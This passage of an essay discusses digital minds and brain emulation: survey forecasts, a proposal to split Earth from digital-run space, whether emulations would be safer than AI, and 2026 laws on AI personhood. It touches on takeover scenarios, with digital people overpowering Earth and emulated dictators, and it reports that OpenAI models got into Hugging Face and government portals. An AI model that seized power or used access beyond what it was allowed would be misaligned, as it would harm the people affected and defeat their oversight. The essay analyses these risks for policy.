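| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60 per cent |
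| Share who think digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50 per cent |
| Share who think they should also have civil rights, such as owning themselves | 30 per cent |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5 per cent |

Only a tenth of the participants expected most citizens to support civil rights for digital minds. If most citizens don't support these rights, digital minds probably won't gain political power through a popular vote in the first decade. They could still gain it through the courts, or because companies found it useful to let them own property and sign contracts. Public support might also grow. Several participants noted that protection from harm has often come before civil rights.

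Support for protecting digital minds may also have little practical effect. Participants compared digital minds to farm animals, whose treatment many people condemn while still buying meat. They also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish in total. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds' combined capacity for welfare would match that of a billion humans. Enormous numbers of digital minds could exist while citizens were still arguing about whether there were any.

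These forecasts are weak evidence about emulations, because participants were picturing machine-learning systems. An emulated woman who remembers her neighbours' names might win their support more easily than those systems would. But people seem more willing to attribute experience to chatbots than to emulations, so she might find it harder than a chatbot would to persuade strangers that she has experiences.

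### Giving each form its own territory

Caviola tentatively proposes separate jurisdictions so that biological and digital people can coexist. Biological people would have sole political authority on Earth, and self-determining digital minds would govern the rest of the reachable universe. Digital people could visit, work and trade on Earth, with some restrictions, but they couldn't vote or hold office there. Biological people could keep their willing servants and any AI without moral status.

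Under this division, Earth would receive only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and digital people would have nearly all the energy in the solar system, as well as every other star. An advantage of the proposal is that they would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Caviola suggests that they might tolerate us if we used less than 0.00001 per cent of their resources, and Earth's share of the sunlight is about two hundred times smaller than that.

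The arrangement would be harder on the first digital people. They would live in data centres on Earth, because they would have nowhere else to go, and many would have biological relatives. A woman who uploaded in Cleveland would lose her vote in the only place she had ever lived. If she moved to the Moon, a signal to Cleveland and back would take about 2.6 seconds, which would feel like 43 minutes to someone running a thousand times faster than a human. Governments would have to choose between expelling people like her and keeping a permanent class of residents without votes.

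Caviola compares the border to the one between the United States and Canada, where the United States could invade but generally respects Canada's sovereignty. But he adds that if a peaceful little country spent trillions of dollars on each of its citizens while people elsewhere went hungry, its neighbours might feel justified in taking some of its resources. Digital people might come to feel the same about Earth.

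If respect for borders failed, biological people would have few ways to enforce the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an industry based in space would hold the "upper ground", since anyone who followed it would have to escape Earth's gravity. Earth would be at a severe disadvantage in a war against everyone else. Biological people could threaten to destroy computers on Earth, but this would deter nobody once most digital people lived elsewhere.

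Treaty bots, the AI enforcers that Bostrom and Shulman describe, might work better if both sides built them before either became dominant. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, agreements enforced this way could last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. This would protect Earth, but it could also permanently disenfranchise the Cleveland woman's descendants. A treaty could avoid this by letting later generations change the terms if both sides agree.

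There is also nobody yet who can agree to the division on behalf of digital people. Humans could agree on it among themselves and then design digital people to respect it, but people who had no chance to refuse an agreement have less reason to feel bound by it. Separate jurisdictions might therefore work best as a voluntary option, with some territory guaranteeing a biological way of life and digital people free to found their own communities elsewhere. Someone would still have to enforce this arrangement, but nobody would have to leave home.

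### Whether emulated humans would be safer than AI

Some people have seen emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer, because an emulated human would at least begin with familiar motives. Schons studied the subject mainly because he hoped that transferring thought and behaviour from human brains into AI models would make them act more in line with human values. He is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

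In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that emulations would be more dangerous than AI. Having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires. Stalin had human desires, and people would not need locks if they were reliably good to one another. A truly aligned AI would want only what was best for the people it served, whereas even good parents have interests of their own. An emulated human could copy, speed up and improve herself, and Dearnaley expects this much power to corrupt almost anyone. Even someone who raised her intelligence far beyond human level would be at the mercy of a rival who had gone further, so most emulations would lose out too.

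Dearnaley also rejects the idea that virtual luxury would satisfy a digital dictator. Dictators want obedience and admiration as well as palaces, and they rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. He concludes that society needs aligned AI before it allows uploading, so that a legal system much more intelligent than the emulations can police them.

He is a little unfair to emulations when he compares them with an AI as trustworthy as an angel, which nobody knows how to build. An ordinary emulated human might well be safer than an AI whose motives nobody understands. Societies have long experience of limiting human ambition with elections, courts and rivals. That experience would apply best to emulations that ran at human speed and couldn't improve themselves, but those would also be the least able to compete with advanced AI.

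A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggests editing and monitoring an emulation, which might work better than doing the same to an artificial network because researchers know something about how brains work. The commenter admits that enslaving and experimenting on a human-like mind would be dystopian, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Editing would also weaken the argument for using an emulation, because each change would make the mind less like the humans whose behaviour we know, and the emulation would have good reason to resent the people who made the changes.

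If ordinary human motives are the safeguard, it matters whose brain is uploaded first. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection process that draws on how the first astronauts were chosen. Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65 who were compassionate, satisfied with life and not much interested in power. The selectors would exclude people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence, as well as the project's staff and their relatives. After an application and deliberately tedious tests, the finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project's resources allowed. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers together, in case one of them behaved badly.

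Such tests could exclude some obviously unsuitable people, but they would only show how candidates behave with little power. A woman's kindness at forty may not show how she would treat a million copies of herself. Uploading a team would help more, since its members could watch one another, but only if they had equal access to hardware. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether an emulation would have to honour a contract that the original person signed. If not, a volunteer's promise to work on AI safety wouldn't bind the emulation expected to do the work.

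If the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, the selectors might not have a person to choose, and interviews with donors would reveal little about how the emulations would behave.

Timing is a bigger problem. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89 per cent of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work. AI is already causing the kind of trouble emulation was supposed to prevent. Pessarini's September 2026 report for the news agency EFE, *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, mentions OpenAI models that had got into the AI platform Hugging Face and Australian government portals.

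AI could speed up emulation, but an AI able to save decades of neuroscience would probably be one of the powerful systems that emulations were meant to replace, so its developers would have to make it safe first. Emulation could come first if governments held AI back for decades and funded neuroscience instead. Otherwise, emulation is more likely to come later, made possible by safe AI.

### Laws and company policies in 2026

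In 2025 Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for digital minds. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention them, and neither does the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at an AI safety summit in 2023. By late 2026, the only laws in force that directly affect a digital person's standing appeared to be the bans on AI personhood in states such as Idaho and Utah. Sponsors of such bans often have other aims. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma lawmaker who proposed one, wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for things like car crashes, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

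Other laws regulate the companies that make or use AI. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule that prevents people sued over harm done by an AI they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The rule is sensible for a chatbot. If a court applied it to an emulated accountant who committed fraud on her own initiative, the court would be treating her as her employer's tool.

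A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 takes effect in January 2027. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), operators may not provide minors with AI companions that present themselves as human, alive or capable of human emotions. The law covers generative AI systems that converse in ordinary language, so it might not apply to an emulation. If it did, an operator hosting an emulated woman could break the law if she truthfully told her young nephew that she missed him.

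In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could own and run, according to Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that there would be no human to hold responsible, and that prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that authorities could fine such a company, seize its assets, disable it or dissolve it.

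Reports differ on how much human involvement the bill requires. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites an analysis that found the original text let AI agents fill a company's board. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, that the company would still need a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. In August the leader of the governing party's senators said they wanted to require identifiable humans. The bill was still in committee in late September.

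As iProfesional explains, the legal person would be the company, not the AI. But this is the kind of practical reform that Caviola thinks could give digital minds power before anyone decides whether they deserve rights. The most permissive version of the bill might open the same loophole as Idaho's law by letting a digital person run the company that owns her computer. Disabling the company's software could then mean imprisoning or killing her.

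Company policies on model welfare are a separate matter, since they concern the possible interests of AI systems a company has trained, whether or not those systems are persons. According to Caviola and Saad, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged by early 2025 that digital minds might arise from current AI development. It had started a research programme and published welfare assessments of a model. Later that year it let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the weights (the learned numerical settings) of its publicly released models. These measures resemble a right to leave and a right to a backup, but they are the company's own commitments, which a model can't enforce in court. They also don't cover emulations, or give anyone a vote, an income or a choice of host.

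### Which decisions depend on the answer

Many decisions about digital people depend on whether such people could exist, not on whether future people should be digital. Someone who hopes nobody ever uploads their mind still has a reason to forbid torturing anyone who does. The table sorts the main decisions.

| Decision | Depends on which form is better? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing powerful AI and assigning liability for harm | No | The damage is the same whatever caused it |
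| Preventing a few owners from controlling most computing | No | Concentrated power threatens biological people too |
| Protecting systems that might be conscious | No | Only their chance of being conscious matters |
| Limiting copying and the votes of copies | No | Mass copying could overwhelm an election whichever form is better |
| Letting consenting adults upload | Partly | Safety and consent matter, but so does how much there is to gain |
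| Funding emulation or medical rejuvenation | Partly | Both have other uses, but they lead towards different forms |
| Reserving land and resources for a biological population | Partly | Living people need them anyway, but a permanent reserve assumes that biological life should continue |
| Encouraging parents to have digital or biological children | Yes | The policy favours one form for people who can't choose |
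| Replacing humanity, or forbidding digital persons permanently | Yes | Either policy would decide the matter for everyone |

Governments can act on the first four rows now, and good rules on them would be useful even if emulation never worked. They can postpone the last two as long as nobody forces a decision. The partial cases allow temporary answers, such as funding both kinds of research and reserving land for a century at a time.

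Space settlement may not allow so much delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the first ships to other stars wouldn't need to carry living humans, since a small probe could carry the information and machinery to start a civilisation. Digital people would suit the journey much better than biological ones. Whoever arrived first might be able to defend a star system against everyone who came later, so a single company could determine the form of most future people by launching early. They expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. They suggest requiring broad international consent for any mission beyond the solar system. This rule wouldn't favour either form and would give later generations a chance to choose.
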